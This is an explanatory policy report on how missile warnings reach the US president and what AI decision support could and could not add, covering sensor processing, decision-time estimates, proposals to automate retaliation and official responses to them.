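# AI decision support in nuclear crises: what human operators can and cannot check

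## How a missile warning reaches the person who decides

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, command centres, networks and procedures a government uses to learn of an attack, decide on a response and direct its nuclear forces. The American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Many date from the Cold War and the Pentagon is now replacing them, which is one reason artificial intelligence is under discussion. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which is responsible for nuclear forces), told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human "in the loop", meaning roughly that nothing happens until a person approves it.

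Decision support software informs, summarises or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Whether that person can catch the software's mistakes depends a good deal on their place in the chain of warning and command and on what information reaches them. The chain is best documented for the United States, though much of it remains secret. The fullest public accounts rely on one official handbook and the recollections of former officials.

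The decision draws on two kinds of warning. Early warning comes from satellites that detect missile launches and radars that detect missiles in flight, in time to act before impact. Strategic warning comes hours or days ahead, from intelligence that an attack may be coming, such as unusual movements of an adversary's forces. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) use "strategic warning" more broadly, to include the missile sensors too. The narrower sense is more useful here because a heat reading taken a minute ago and an analyst's view of an adversary's intentions are different kinds of evidence and go wrong in different ways.

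### From heat plume to assessment

If Russia launched an intercontinental ballistic missile at the United States, the first American equipment to detect it would probably be a satellite of the Space-Based Infrared System, whose sensors pick up the heat of the rocket's exhaust while the engines burn. The satellite sends its readings to ground stations for processing. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that the data then go to three places at once: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

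At this stage the warning teams know that something hot has risen from a particular place and which way it is heading, but not what it carries. Some countries are building missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Knight-Boyle points out that no early-warning sensor can tell the two apart in flight. The teams also cannot be sure of the target if the missile releases a hypersonic glider, which can change course after it separates from the rocket.

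Blair (2019) reconstructed the sequence step by step in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, an unofficial account that later writers rely on heavily. In his account, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must tell their commanders whether they initially have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. A great many sensor readings are therefore already reduced to a single word before anyone adds a language model.

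Radar next tracks the missile in mid-flight. The United States runs five large early-warning radars of one family, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. They bounce radio waves off the missile, and computers use the resulting track to estimate where it came from and where it will land. Infrared satellites measure heat and radars measure echoes, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. For example, a reflection that looks like a rocket plume to a satellite returns no radar echo. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should both detect an attack before anyone treats it as real.

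It is less clear how strictly the two-source rule is applied in practice. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's sequence of events, the president is on the line and already briefed before the radars have detected anything. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of AI and NC3 modernisation, also allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The most likely reading is that the second source is needed for the most confident assessment but not for the telephone call. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under pressure might order a launch before any radar data arrived. Hays also notes that the United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so a second detection of a missile from the south could come late or not at all.

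The two-sensor rule reduces false positives (alarms when there is no attack) but increases false negatives (attacks that raise no alarm). If two independent sensors each raise a false alarm in one test out of 100, they will both do so in only one out of 10,000. But if each also misses one real attack in 100, a system that requires both to detect an attack will miss about two in 100. Some attacks might trip neither sensor. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

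The official description of this stage is drier. The Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 nuclear handbook, divides the work into four steps:

- Surveillance: the sensors detect events, and their operators identify and report them.
- Correlation: staff and computers combine the sensor data with intelligence about anything potentially hostile.
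- Warning: automated displays show the events, and staff confirm them in voice conferences with the sensor sites.
- Assessment: the commander of NORAD judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

The voice conferences let the warning centre speak to the people who run the sensor, separately from whatever the display shows. The last step, which specialists call attack assessment, does not follow a formula. The Pentagon says it relies on sensor information and on the commander's judgement of whether that information is valid.

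### The conference, the order and the crews

A missile warning passes up the chain of command in a series of calls. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, described them to Knight-Boyle as a "graduated set of activities that occur from the bottom up". Advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then more senior people join, and the president joins if the matter is serious enough. The president is more likely to join if the confidence level is high, if other intelligence supports the warning, or if there is already a crisis with the country concerned. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip the intermediate ranks. The Pentagon command centre would contact the White House Military Office, which would connect the president to a secure line.

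The president receives a spoken assessment on this emergency conference. According to Blair, the STRATCOM commander normally describes the threat, sets out the possible responses and their consequences, and recommends one. A dozen or so other senior people may join in time, but they mostly listen unless the president asks for their views. None of them has a veto, and the Congressional Research Service states in a separate note on launch authority that the president needs nobody's agreement, from the military or from Congress.

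The president can choose among strike options that planners have prepared in advance, ask STRATCOM to draw up another if time allows, or wait. Launching on warning means ordering retaliation based on warning data, before the enemy warheads land. American forces are ready to do this, and their procedures were built for it, but no rule requires it. Submarines at sea and bombers already in the air might well survive a first strike, so the president could instead "ride out" the attack, as Dumbacher puts it in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, and respond once its nature was clear. Missiles in silos are more vulnerable because an attacker knows where they are, and the fear of losing them creates much of the pressure to fire within the half-hour or so that a missile from Russia takes to arrive.

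If the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The president reads out a code from a plastic card to prove his identity and names an option. The Pentagon command centre then turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that prove the order is genuine. Formally, the order travels through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the regional or functional commanders, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*. In Blair's account, it goes straight from the command centre to the crews, without the chairman's direct involvement.

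The crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. Neither kind of missile can be recalled after launch.

These later checks establish only that the order came from the president and that nobody has tampered with it. The message contains no sensor data, and a crew in a silo field has no way to ask whether the attack is real. Anyone who wants to question the warning has to do so earlier, in the warning centres or on the conference call, where decision-support software would also be used.

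### Rules, classifiers and language models

Computers have helped warn of attack since the 1950s, when the air-defence system SAGE linked radars to control centres through one of the first computer networks (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). "AI in nuclear warning" can therefore refer to quite different things, and arguments about it often go wrong as a result.

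The oldest kind of automation follows fixed rules. Programmers decide that a heat source above a certain brightness, moving along a certain kind of path, should raise an alert. The same reading always gives the same result, and an engineer can look up the rule that produced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile early warning relies on this type of software, with human operators validating its output. The software is least reliable in situations its programmers did not foresee.

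Engineers build a trained classifier by giving a program many labelled examples, say of rocket plumes and of other hot things, instead of writing the rule themselves. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program can then assign a new reading to a category, usually with a score. Testers can measure how often it is right on cases like the ones it learned from, but they may not be able to say why it gave a particular answer, and they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test it on. Dumbacher calls the shortage of good training data a notable obstacle for early warning. Mishra and Reiner report some machine learning in peripheral parts of the existing system. Their main example is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

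Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word, and a large enough model can turn a stack of reports into a fluent paragraph. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, considers them the riskiest of the three for nuclear use because they can state falsehoods with confidence and their inner workings are opaque. An operator can trace a rule-based alert to a threshold and a classifier's score to a record of test results, but may be unable to trace a language model's sentence to anything unless the designers have made the model provide its sources.

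There is little public evidence that language models have entered the American warning chain. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, and cite the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear laboratories. But those projects involve research tasks and model evaluation, and the laboratories do not run the warning system. Dumbacher, who worked on nuclear policy in government, expects most of the current upgrades to replace analogue equipment with digital and add little machine learning. She thinks the likely exceptions are planning, intelligence data and early warning, the areas most relevant here. According to Hays, the new generation of warning satellites will be more numerous and vary more in quality than the old one. Some will lack the formal certification that nuclear systems undergo, and it is not settled how much weight their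 data should get relative to data from certified sensors.

Any of these programs can inform a decision, recommend one or make one. A display that shows twelve tracks heading for the missile fields informs the decision. Software that ranks the strike options makes a recommendation, which is currently the STRATCOM commander's job. A machine that sent the launch order without anyone's approval would be making the decision, which US policy forbids. Informing and recommending can be hard to tell apart. In Blair's sequence, a "medium" or "high" from the warning teams triggers the call to the president. If software supplied that word, or influenced the team to choose it, it would escalate the crisis without recommending anything.

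### Other nuclear states

Much less is public about the other nuclear powers. Saltini and colleagues place Russia closest to the United States, with a vast and ageing network under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system and less old hardware to work around, a contrast that the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* also draws. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. Britain and France disclose little about how a warning would reach their leaders. Britain bases its nuclear weapons entirely on submarines, and France relies on submarines and aircraft, so neither has missile silos that an attack could destroy. Saltini (2023) found that all five states see value in AI for early threat detection and decision support. All five also endorse human oversight of nuclear decisions, though it is unclear how far they agree on what that means.

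Russia's Perimeter system, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", has no close counterpart elsewhere. It entered Soviet service in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, said a senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. Seismic, radiation and pressure sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected explosions and the lines to the General Staff were down, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

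Accounts differ on whether Perimeter needs those officers to launch. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that the system, once activated, would launch everything automatically. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said the same year that his colleagues had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, agreed that the automatic version was never built and said Korobushin had advised against it. In 1993 Blair described missiles that could fire automatically, but by 2007 he was calling the system "semi-automatic". Most later accounts, including that of Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, support the version with a human crew. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still operating, but that does not settle whether it is automatic.

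Yarynich described Perimeter as partly a protection against false alarms. Because it responds to explosions on the ground, a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the missiles were real.

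## The argument that nuclear tasks are too fast for people

If Yarynich was right, Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. The American case for automation mostly starts from the worry that a president under attack would have no time to wait, and that people are too slow to interpret the warning data and act on it before the missiles land. A few writers want software to choose the retaliation and order it. The officers who run the nuclear forces reject that and want software to get information and options to the president sooner. Both positions depend on how many minutes the president would have and what would use them up.

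### The time budget

The decision window is the missile's flight time minus the time people and machines need for everything besides deciding. Blair's 2019 timeline is detailed enough to calculate this. In his schedule, Russia fires missiles from its own territory, the first warheads land 27 minutes later at the earliest, and the last American silo missiles have launched by then.

A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast leaves far less time. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) put its flight at 15 minutes. The table applies the steps of Blair's 2019 schedule to this shorter flight, first at the same pace and then with the fastest times from the 2018 article, which are 30 seconds for the briefing and less than five minutes from the president's order to the launch.

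| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine | Nearby submarine, fastest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time to first impact | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams make a first assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| STRATCOM commander briefs the president | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| President gives the order, command centre sends it | 3 | 3 | 5 for this and the next two steps |
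| Crews check the order and prepare | 2 | 2 | |
| Missiles leave their silos | 5 | 5 | |
| **Left for deciding** | **7** | **−5** | **0.5** |

Seven minutes is in the middle of the range of estimates for the intercontinental case. Blair himself gave six minutes or less in the 2018 article and at most 10 in The Japan Times (2017). *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives fewer than 10, after a briefing that may last less than a minute. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three minutes at best, once the warning staff have checked for a false alarm. Nobody has timed the process in a real attack, and small changes in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot. For instance, one of Blair's two articles allows five minutes between the president's order and the last launch and the other allows 10, though the shorter figure may count only the time until the first missiles leave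 their silos.

In the submarine case, the president has no time to decide at the ordinary pace, because the steps take five minutes longer than the missile's flight. At the fastest pace, the president has about half a minute. These figures assume that the missile threatens the silos, which are in the Great Plains and the northern Rockies. If its target were Washington, the president would only need to send an order before the impact, and the crews could do the rest afterwards. Without the seven minutes that the crews and missiles need, the president would have about two minutes at the ordinary pace.

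Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) worried more about an attack of this kind on the national leadership than about any other threat to decision time. Congress required their study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, for which they interviewed 33 specialists, including retired STRATCOM commanders.

### What two minutes would add

Suppose software cut the first assessment from three minutes to one. The president would then have nine minutes instead of seven in the intercontinental case. On Lewis's figures, the window would grow from two or three minutes to four or five, and in the fastest version of the submarine case, from half a minute to two and a half. These gains are proportionally large.

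The extra minutes come at the start, however, when there is the least evidence. In Blair's schedule, the radars detect the missiles between 10 and 15 minutes after launch. Faster software cannot make this happen sooner, because it depends on when the missiles rise into the radars' view. The president would therefore have two more minutes to consider a warning from satellites alone, but would still have between two and seven minutes after radar confirmation.

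Processing also takes up little of the missile's flight time. In the intercontinental case, the steps other than deciding take 20 of the 27 minutes, and the first assessment takes only three of those. Getting the president and advisers on the line takes about five, and the silo missiles need another five to launch in their programmed order. According to Blair's 2018 article, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the STRATCOM commander. A program that classified rocket plumes faster would not have helped get advisers on the call.

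Chambers and colleagues concluded that in a large-scale attack, even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They put more weight on preparing the advisers, most of whom start the job with very little exposure to nuclear procedures.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known case for full automation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were causing "attack-time compression", and that the existing command system might soon be too slow for a president to use. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the software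 would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat.

The proposal drew immediate comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*, including in the headline of Field (2019), "Strangelove redux". The two men returned to the proposal in March 2024 in a War on the Rocks article, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

The 2019 article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin offered three alternatives: building forces that could absorb a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to strike, and putting the enemy under the same time pressure. They said their main concern was getting people to face the problem, whichever solution they chose. They also thought AI that merely assisted people, as decision support does, would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

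Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The president has to order retaliation before the enemy's warheads land.
2. That leaves only minutes.
3. The data are more than people can work through in those minutes.
4. Machines can do the work at least as reliably.
5. Machines must therefore do it.

STRATCOM's commanders accept much of this argument but not its conclusion. General Cotton said in October 2024 that his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios", but that AI must never make the decisions for them. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also reports his more specific remarks from the following month. If the president asked how to carry out a task, Cotton wanted to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted to use the terabytes of data that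 would "otherwise hit the floor" and to know the state of his own forces sooner. He ruled out anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the American missiles.

Admiral Richard Correll, who succeeded Cotton in December 2025, took a similar position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* quotes him on using "data advantage, for decision advantage". In 2026 he told an intelligence conference that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. He said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he added that AI will not replace people for key decisions.

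This case is reasonable, but it differs from Lowther and McGiffin's. Cotton was talking about planning work that now takes hours, and Correll about intelligence that might arrive days before an attack, so neither example comes from the last few minutes before impact.

### Whether retaliation has to come before impact

Launching before impact matters mainly for the silo missiles. Blair says the submarine force can wait months for an order. Even in his fast schedule, the submarines don't start firing until 35 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer requires the quick launch of land-based missiles.

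Chambers and colleagues are more sympathetic to quick launch, but they too see little reason to hurry in most attacks. If an enemy targeted a small number of silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other silo missiles, plus its submarines and bombers. They think the pressure to fire would be high only if a massive strike on American nuclear forces looked likely to succeed, and they call such a strike extremely unlikely.

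The Council on Foreign Relations points out that any nuclear explosion on American soil would be catastrophic, and Lowther and McGiffin count the deaths of many Americans among the drawbacks of absorbing a first strike before retaliating. But a retaliatory launch does not stop missiles that are already in the air. In Blair's schedule, American warheads reach Russia 50 to 60 minutes after the Russian launch, at least 20 minutes after the first explosions in the United States. Once an attack is under way, firing early can save American lives only by destroying weapons that Russia has not yet used.

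Deterrence is a better argument for speed. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the ability to launch quickly because a Russian planner who cannot count on destroying the silos is less likely to attack. They also doubt that a pledge to give up that ability would help, since a secret pledge might leak and a public one would weaken the threat. This is a good reason to have the option and make sure Russia knows about it, but it does not oblige a president to use it. Chambers and colleagues stress that the president can always wait and gather more information.

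In practice, a president may come under heavy pressure to launch before impact even where there is no military need to. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the United States could take the first wave of an attack, but that the people running operations never accepted this and built procedures that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Blair reports that officers call this "jamming" the president, and that exercises still included it in 2018. NTI's *New Interactive* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general, telling an interviewer that the system "is not designed to debate the decision".

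An attack on the command system is the hardest case for those who favour waiting. Submarines can wait months to fire only if someone survives to give the order and can send it. Chambers and colleagues accept that a president who thought the communications network was fragile, or did not expect to live, might feel pressed to act at once. Blair, who would abolish the silo missiles, agrees that the command system is vulnerable. They all propose strengthening it. O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the main published reply to Lowther and McGiffin, likewise suggests mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and even sealed instructions aboard the submarines, none of which requires software to make decisions.

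### What hypersonic weapons change

Lowther and McGiffin base their claim that time is shrinking largely on new Russian and Chinese weapons. They quote an engineer from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, however, a missile covers only about 540 kilometres in six minutes. It would need nearly an hour and a half to fly from Moscow to Washington, about three times as long as an intercontinental ballistic missile takes. The short warning comes from launching close to the target, which submarines have been able to do for decades.

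O'Brien points out that over a long path hypersonic gliders are slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so the president would have more time before impact. The warning staff would probably know how many gliders were coming, though not exactly where each would land.

That deals with flight time, but the quality of the warning is still a problem. Chambers and colleagues write that existing radars and satellites are poorly placed to detect and characterise fast, manoeuvring weapons. The satellites should still detect the rocket that launches a glider, since it is as hot as any other rocket. But radar confirmation could come late, so the president might have fewer minutes of good information despite the longer flight.

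The remaining weapons on the list may not give much warning. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take indirect routes. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026, the chairman, Roger Wicker, said that China had flown a missile that could drop nuclear warheads from orbit with "virtually no warning". These developments are worrying, but faster analysis is the wrong remedy, because software has nothing to process if the sensors do not detect the weapon. Better sensors would help, and so would forces and leaders that could survive an attack.

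A sudden attack on the American homeland is also the least likely of the crises that Chambers and colleagues examined. They thought a president was more likely to face the decision after an adversary had used nuclear weapons in a regional war. The president would then have reasons to respond within hours or a few days, such as wavering allies or fear of another strike, but no fixed deadline. They found one other situation that could leave only minutes to decide, in which intelligence shows that an adversary is about to fire and the president considers destroying its weapons first.

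### When the data pile up

American forces collect more data than people can read. O'Brien cites a 2014 finding that the US Navy was using as little as 5% of the data from its sensors, and that only about a fifth of what its analysts could retrieve was relevant to their task. As early as 1966, the CIA's inspector general reported that information was overwhelming the agency's analysts.

O'Brien's best example is from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Together the pictures were strong evidence that nuclear warheads had reached the island, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba. Software that connected the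 pictures in October could have changed how they judged the risk.

The analysts had weeks to make that connection, and failed because the evidence was scattered among everything else. In the last minutes before impact, by contrast, the president hears a short spoken assessment of how many missiles are coming, from where, towards what, and how certain this is. A person can take in that much information, but it is hard to know whether to believe it.

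The warning crews have a heavier load. Blair wrote in 2018 that there were more missile launches to track than ever, because China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran had all sped up their programmes. The crews in Colorado and Nebraska had to look at at least one event every day, and they had three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary assessment. Several ambiguous launches had led to calls to the president. Help with sorting these events would be welcome if it did not make the mistakes worse.

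Chambers and colleagues would rather focus on the earlier stage. During the Cold War, staff across the government followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day so they could recognise departures from it. That practice has faded, and rebuilding it would let advisers start thinking before a missile was in the air. A false positive would also do less harm, because it would set off planning instead of a launch. They admit that analysts might read too much into an adversary's movements, but they consider the risk manageable. Correll's hope that AI will notice signs of change applies much better to this stage than to the final half-hour.

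Too much data and too little time could coincide in one situation, an all-out attack in the middle of a long conventional war. Chambers and colleagues note that the enemy might by then have damaged the warning sensors, and staff would have to work out what was happening from whatever remained. An automated system could be most useful at that point, but it would also have the worst data. O'Brien expects an adversary to feed false information to American sensors before a war and to cut off the data once it starts. He contrasts this with the board game Go, at which AI beat the best human players and in which the players always know where the pieces are. Lowther and McGiffin had used the same game to concede a related point, that a nuclear war offers no practice rounds from which a system could learn.

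### Whether machines must decide

Whether machines can do this work reliably depends on how they turn sensor readings into an assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists hazards, such as hallucination and software vulnerabilities, that give reasons to doubt it. Even if machines can do the work reliably, it doesn't follow that they should be given it, because there are other ways to deal with a deadline, including removing the need to meet it. Lowther and McGiffin's own list of alternatives includes a force that can absorb the first strike.

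Even people who favour strong nuclear forces tend not to call for automation. Peters (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He does want the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. O'Brien similarly thinks AI should help with the decision but not make it.

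A state might also automate its response to make its threats more credible, rather than to save time. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out, because automation removes the possibility that a leader will lose their nerve. Schwartz and Horowitz regard this as a dangerous temptation, and it would exist even if every leader had a week to decide.

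### Who gets the time saved

Faster processing lengthens the decision window only if nothing else shortens it, and a rival could shorten it by moving its launchers closer. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the United States place missiles near its adversaries' borders and coasts, in the hope that the shared danger would lead to arms control. Russia or China could do the same, and software that saves two minutes would not make up for halving a missile's flight time.

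It is much less certain that rivals would respond this way to American software in particular. O'Brien notes that Vladimir Putin has openly described Russia's new weapons as a means of getting through missile defences, which is a different aim from leaving the president too little time to decide. A more direct worry is that fast planning tools are as useful for striking first as for striking back. A rival that saw the United States cut the time needed to prepare nuclear options from hours to minutes could not tell which use Washington intended, and might ready its own forces to launch more quickly.

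The United States could also use up the time itself, even if its rivals did nothing. According to Blair, STRATCOM has tried to relieve the pressure on presidents by starting the emergency procedure earlier, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. That gives the president more time, but the conference begins with weaker evidence, and presidents hear about more launches that turn out to be harmless. If software made the first assessment two minutes faster, commanders could use those minutes to wait for better data, but they could just as easily call the president sooner.

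### Which tasks outrun a person

Choosing a route for a message is the clearest case. Major General Ty Neuman, who oversees plans at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and land-based missiles, told a 2025 panel that signals in a future network would go "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised. He did not think a human operator could work out which path was safest, and he is very probably right. Restoring a broken link while other links are failing is a similar problem. Mistakes in these tasks are also easier to contain. A bad route might delay or lose a genuine order, but it should not make a false one look valid, because crews still compare the codes in the order with their own.

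A communications network that automatically repaired itself could even make the decision to launch less hurried. One of the stronger reasons to launch before impact is the fear that no order will get through afterwards. Quick repair would weaken that reason, so the president could more safely wait.

People also cannot match tracks fast enough once there are more than a few missiles. The task involves working out whether a hot spot in satellite data and a radar echo come from the same object, and repeating this for hundreds of objects every few seconds. Computers have long done this work, and nobody seriously proposes giving it back to people.

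Judging whether the attack is real must be done quickly, but warning crews already make an initial judgment within three minutes, and they practice regularly. A program could be quicker, but that alone does not show that the job is beyond people, and the three minutes include time for crews to question what is on the screen.

The case for speed in preparing options depends on the type of crisis. Blair says an existing plan takes minutes to carry out, while a new one can take hours or days to draw up. In the shortest crises the president would choose from existing plans, so Cotton's tools would add little. They would matter more in a regional war, where planners must adapt old plans to an unexpected situation. The deadline is less strict in that case and people have time to examine the software's output, though they might not take that time if the president were waiting on the line.

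Presenting the situation to the president falls somewhere in between. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues found that in the shortest crises the president would probably get the assessment by voice or video call, without the visual aids available for, say, a hurricane. The Air Force was leading work on a tool to provide them. A good picture could save a minute of explanation, but Chambers and colleagues warned that its designers would have to be sure of the data behind it.

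All the other tasks are supposed to make time for deliberation. Seven minutes is very little time to decide whether to kill millions of people. The decision is difficult because the president has to judge what the adversary intends, how it will react and whether any response would leave the country better off, not because of processing speed. Software cannot make a person think faster, but it can shorten the steps that come before this judgement or replace the judgement itself.

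Another reason Neuman wanted people kept in the loop was that corrupted data could mislead an AI system, and someone had to make sure the information was right. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks about speed. If the system is there because people cannot keep up with the data, it is unclear how a person could confirm in time that the data are correct.

### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

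Intercepting a missile is another task that can happen too fast for a person. It was central to a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put a hypothetical question to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Albergotti's (2026) account, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Michael asked in early December 2025 whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with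 Anthropic during the attack.

In late February, a defence official gave a different version in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. The official said the meeting took place the previous month, which would be January. In this version the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the official summed up Amodei's answer as saying that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Both versions apparently describe the same exchange, since the article credits Albergotti's outlet, Semafor, with reporting the meeting first.

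Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract wording the company had proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defence. No transcript is public, and both accounts of Amodei's reply come from unnamed people on the government's side, so there is no good way to establish what he said.

If he did suggest a telephone call, it was a poor answer, because nobody could negotiate a software licence during a missile's flight. But the question was about shooting down a missile, where the case for speed is much stronger than it is for retaliation. An interceptor has to launch while the missile is still within reach. A mistaken launch would waste one of about 44 interceptors, which have hit their targets in roughly 55% of tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *'A House of Dynamite': Minute-By-Minute Watch-Along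 Guide* (2025). A president who delays retaliation can still order it later from the submarines, and retaliating by mistake could start a nuclear war.

Neither account describes the Pentagon asking for Claude to take part in a decision to retaliate. A senior defence official said in a statement to The Washington Post that a human remains in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that no policy to hand those decisions to AI was under consideration. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the Post's report.

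## How automated analysis turns sensor data into an assessment

The Pentagon's promise to keep a human in the loop applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Well before anyone faces that decision, computers have discarded most of the sensor data and interpreted the rest. A commander who wants to question the assessment needs some idea of how the data was filtered and interpreted.

### From hot spot to predicted target

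The most useful public description of the processing is in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report covers satellites that contractors are still building, but the older systems follow much the same steps and do more of the work on the ground.

An infrared satellite's detector converts incoming heat radiation into electrical signals and builds an image, much as a digital camera does with light. A rocket plume appears as a bright point against the Earth, but many other things are bright too. The Defense Support Program satellites, which gave missile warning from 1970 until the US Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, as Albon (2026) notes in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. A radar's raw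 reading is an echo. Its delay gives the object's distance, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding.

Software then subtracts the expected background and passes only the readings above a set strength, called the detection threshold, to the later steps.

A bright point in a single image could be a glint of sunlight, so the software compares successive images and links the points that could be one moving object into a track. According to GAO, each satellite forms two-dimensional tracks on board, recording an object's position, its motion across the field of view and its brightness. The satellite sends these tracks to the ground as messages in a standard format. People later in the process therefore normally work from a short message rather than the original images.

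Next, a program classifies the track by comparing its speed, altitude and other features with those of known missiles. It either labels the track as a missile or rejects it as something else.

A single satellite measures the direction to an object but not its distance. If a second satellite sees the same object from another angle, software on the ground can combine the two-dimensional tracks into a three-dimensional one. This is a simple case of sensor fusion, which means combining the readings of several sensors into one picture or track. Radar can add a measured distance. Fusion can also introduce an error that no single sensor makes, because software that pairs tracks from two different objects can produce a neat track for an object that does not exist.

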